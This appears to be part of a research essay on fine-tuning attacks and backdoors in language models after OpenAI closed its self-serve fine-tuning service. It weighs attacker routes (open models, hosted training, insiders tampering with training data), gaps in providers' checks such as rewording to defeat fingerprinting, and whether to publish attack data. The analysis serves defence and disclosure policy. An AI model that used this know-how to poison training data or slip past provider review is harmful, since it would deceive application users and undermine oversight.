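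Google and Amazon haven't followed OpenAI. In May 2026, businesses could still tune Google's Gemini models through Google's cloud and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's, according to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). Amazon also lets customers tune its Nova 2 models. Anthropic's 2024 announcement covered only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model. By June 2026, Microsoft's catalogue included Claude Opus 4.7. Microsoft also offers a preview of tuning for Ministral 3B, a small 2024 model from the French company Mistral.

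A new attacker therefore can't get a tuned OpenAI model just by opening an account. They would need Microsoft's approval to tune GPT-5, control of an existing customer's account, or a way to alter an existing customer's training data. But OpenAI let customers keep access because they had recently used a tuned model, not because it had found them trustworthy, so an attacker who was already active would have kept access too.

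### How many people the service reaches

When OpenAI added features to its fine-tuning service, it said that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the service opened in August 2023. It hasn't said how many remain. Microsoft reported "hundreds of customers" for tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in a notice about extending support for them.

A few hundred customers can still have many users. In the same notice, Microsoft said these customers had processed trillions of tokens with their tuned models. If an average exchange takes 1,000 tokens, each trillion tokens is a billion exchanges. Some of those will have been automated tasks whose output no one read, but even a rarely triggered backdoor in a popular application could affect many people.

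The service also becomes easier to police as it shrinks. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, only about 5% of the auditing agent's flags were correct. If nine in ten honest jobs disappeared and every attacker stayed, that share would rise to about 36%, and human reviewers could check every flagged job in about 78 hours instead of 530. Some attackers would leave too, so the real improvement would be smaller.

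### Why OpenAI is closing its service

OpenAI's stated reason is commercial. In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", it wrote, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't mention safety in the quoted text.

Some customers suspect other motives. One, in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, thought the company might want to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, guessed that OpenAI lacked computing power to spare. Both guesses are plausible, because tuned models need storage and serving capacity that OpenAI could use for its newest models.

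Digital Matters points out that OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the January shutdown, although it normally promises at least six for a generally available model. OpenAI's policy allows less notice when safety or compliance requires it, so the short notice could be a sign of a safety problem. But the company didn't say that it was using this exception, and Microsoft decided to keep tuning the same models. Both facts make a safety emergency less likely.

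Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that instructions aren't enough because they don't change a model's underlying behaviour. In its example, tuning GPT-4.1 to summarise medical research raised accuracy from 70–80% to 88–95%. Prompts also became much shorter, which cut the cost of running the model to 50–70% of what it had been. Microsoft sells fine-tuning, so it has a reason to choose a favourable example.

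Even those savings can take a while to cover the cost of training. The average job in the study by Egler and colleagues cost $120. Suppose a request costs one cent without tuning and 0.6 cents with it. The customer needs

$120 / $0.004 = 30,000

requests to break even, before paying Microsoft's hourly hosting charge. An honest firm with little traffic has good reason to use instructions. An attacker who expects to steal more than $120 doesn't need the savings.

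### Training an open model instead

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and train it with no provider reading the examples, testing the result or watching the conversations. Nobody can close the attacker's account or retire the model. For a misuse attack, where the attacker is the only user, an open model is usually a much better choice than a closed service.

Closed models used to be clearly more capable, which gave attackers a reason to accept the supervision. In 2024 OpenAI promoted a tuned version of GPT-4o that powered Cosine's coding assistant, Genie, and said it had achieved state-of-the-art results on a software engineering benchmark. The models OpenAI still lets customers tune have mostly lost that advantage. Microsoft's June 2026 catalogue included Kimi K2.6, an open model from China's Moonshot that is a year newer than GPT-4.1. An attacker who wants the most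 capable model to tune would now probably choose an open one, although newer models aren't better at everything, and GPT-5 and the Gemini models may still be worth the trouble for some tasks.

An open model can also spread further. A customer can't publish a tuned GPT-4.1, but the owner of a tuned open model can publish the whole model or a small adapter. Li and colleagues describe such sharing as common. An attacker who publishes a backdoored adapter doesn't have to build an application, because other people may put the adapter into theirs.

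The largest open models need expensive hardware, which an attacker can rent through a hosted training service. Microsoft offers fine-tuning in preview for Llama 3.3 70B, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Thinking Machines Lab also sells training. These companies hold the customer's training data while the job runs and could inspect it as closely as OpenAI does, but it is less clear whether they do. Microsoft's published account of its safety checks names only OpenAI's closed models.

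The move to open models therefore deprives defenders of an outside check, because when a company trains on its own machines, no provider holds the training file or can compare the models from before and after. Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, quoted by Sawers, thinks a few companies are training models more than ever, with their own specialists and hardware, while most others have stopped. Those specialists may be good at spotting tampered data, but nobody else can check for it.

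### Instructions to a closed model

A dishonest application owner who cheats users through written instructions rather than training can also use the newest models. OpenAI's explanation for closing its service applies too, since a model that is better at following an honest shop's instructions is probably also better at following instructions to favour one brand.

But the provider receives instructions with every request and can find dishonest ones by looking for them, without guessing a trigger. With fine-tuning, the evidence is in a training file that the provider may have checked only once.

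Employees and suppliers who can reach only the training data don't have these alternatives. They have to attack whatever model the firm already uses.

### What a trusted provider's name is worth

Fine-tuning a closed model can also make an application look respectable. A hospital or bank may ask a software supplier which model it uses, and its security team may accept an OpenAI model in Microsoft's cloud more readily than an open model on the supplier's own server. But the team would be checking the company that made the base model, and that company doesn't know whether the supplier chose its training examples honestly.

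A well-known model's name helps an attacker less with the general public. Most people who use a shop's assistant never learn which model runs it, and a dishonest owner can claim to use a well-known model while running another. An attacker gains most from actually using that model when the buyer checks contracts or technical records.

### What published papers give an attacker

Papers on fine-tuning attacks often come with code and training data. Betley's team, for instance, released its insecure-code examples. An attacker who uses a released dataset doesn't have to write one, and knows that it has already worked for someone else.

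A published file of bad examples saves an attacker less work than it might seem to, because a language model can write thousands of them. Many of the experiments in this field used data made that way. A provider can also recognise a public file by the digital fingerprints of its examples. Rewording the examples would defeat this check, but an attacker who can do that reliably probably didn't need the file.

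Methods also go out of date. Li and colleagues found that attacks that edit a model's weights were much less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones. In their tests, an attack's success also depended heavily on the model and didn't rise steadily with its size. A criminal who copies a method from a 2023 paper can't assume it will work on a model from 2026.

In October 2026 OpenAI shut down the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Souly et al. and Qi et al. had attacked, and of GPT-4, the target of the first covert fine-tuning study. After 14 January, almost nobody will be able to repeat the experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI. Microsoft's customers can still tune those models, subject to Microsoft's checks. The retirements protect users from exact copies of the attacks, but they also stop researchers from testing new defences on the models on which the attacks worked.

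A paper's general findings stay useful longer than its files. An attacker who reads that a backdoor needs a small and nearly constant number of poisoned examples, or that ordinary topics can act as triggers, can apply this to a new model. Withholding the dataset does little to prevent this, because the useful information is in the paper's main result.

### Release, withholding and advance notice

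The strongest evidence for open release is how other researchers used Betley's work. OpenAI researchers investigated what causes the effect, Schreiber and Goldstein examined which other models show it, and Egler and colleagues used it to test their auditing agent. Defenders could have written their own examples, but then nobody would have known whether a defence had failed or merely faced a different attack.

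Publishing the methods openly also helps people who have no relationship with a provider. A firm that buys training data can use these papers to learn what to look for, and a university group can test a defence on an open model. If only providers had the details, outsiders would have to trust providers' claims about how well the checks work.

The case for withholding material is stronger when it already works against a live service. If a release includes a training file that has passed a provider's current checks, and the settings used to train on it, an attacker can use them the day they are published. Other researchers can learn nearly as much from a description of what the file achieved and which check failed to catch it.

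In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version until November because it feared misuse. This well-known decision concerned a model and not an attack. The delay gave others time to study smaller versions, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't fully test OpenAI's claims about the largest one for most of that year.

Researchers can also share their results with the provider before publishing, as Qi and colleagues did with OpenAI for their 2023 paper. That warning may have contributed to the new safeguards that Fraser and colleagues suspected two years later, but there is no evidence that it did.

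Advance notice works best when the provider can fix the problem quickly, as a software company can often repair a single bug. Some weaknesses in fine-tuning services take longer to fix. A provider can block a particular coded format in a week, but to stop judging examples one at a time, it has to build and test a new kind of review. If researchers waited for a complete fix, they might never publish, and customers would go on trusting checks that don't work. A fixed deadline, agreed in advance, would give the provider time for partial fixes without letting it delay publication indefinitely.

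Contact with a provider can also make a paper safer to publish. OpenAI let Dubiński and colleagues train without its safety filters, so they didn't have to find a way past the filters or describe one in their paper. The filters still need separate testing, but whoever does it can give the details to the provider and publish only the result.

Openly publishing most findings about how models behave seems better than withholding them, because attackers learn little they couldn't find with a few experiments, and defenders gain tests they can share. But researchers have good reason to withhold the exact material that gets past the defenses of a service people still use.

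### Novices, skilled criminals and insiders

A novice gets the most direct help from published code and data, because they may not know how to prepare a file or recognise a successful result. But providers can detect copied material most easily, and a novice without an existing account can no longer tune most of OpenAI's models. They could run the code on a small open model, but to hurt other people with the result, they would need an application that people use, which the papers don't supply. A novice who only wants forbidden answers can download an open model that somebody has already trained not to refuse.

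Skilled criminals could invent most of these attacks themselves, so the papers mainly save them time and failed experiments. At $120 a job, 50 failures would cost $6,000, which is not much for an organised group. Reaching victims is harder. The criminals behind the 2026 attacks on Microsoft's repositories and agent package reached theirs by tampering with ordinary software. Papers on backdoored agents could eventually show criminals how to reach people whose software is well protected.

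Published methods may add the most danger when the reader is an insider. An employee or contractor who prepares training data can already tamper with an application that has real users, and OpenAI's restrictions on new customers don't affect them. They can't run 50 experiments on their employer's account without attracting attention, but they can learn from the literature roughly how much poisoned data they need and that ordinary performance tests will probably look normal. They can also practise on an open model at home, although the result may not carry over to the closed model at work.

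Withholding training files would hardly affect this person, who has to write examples that fit the employer's business anyway. The employer can do more by having a second person review the training data before each fine-tuning job.
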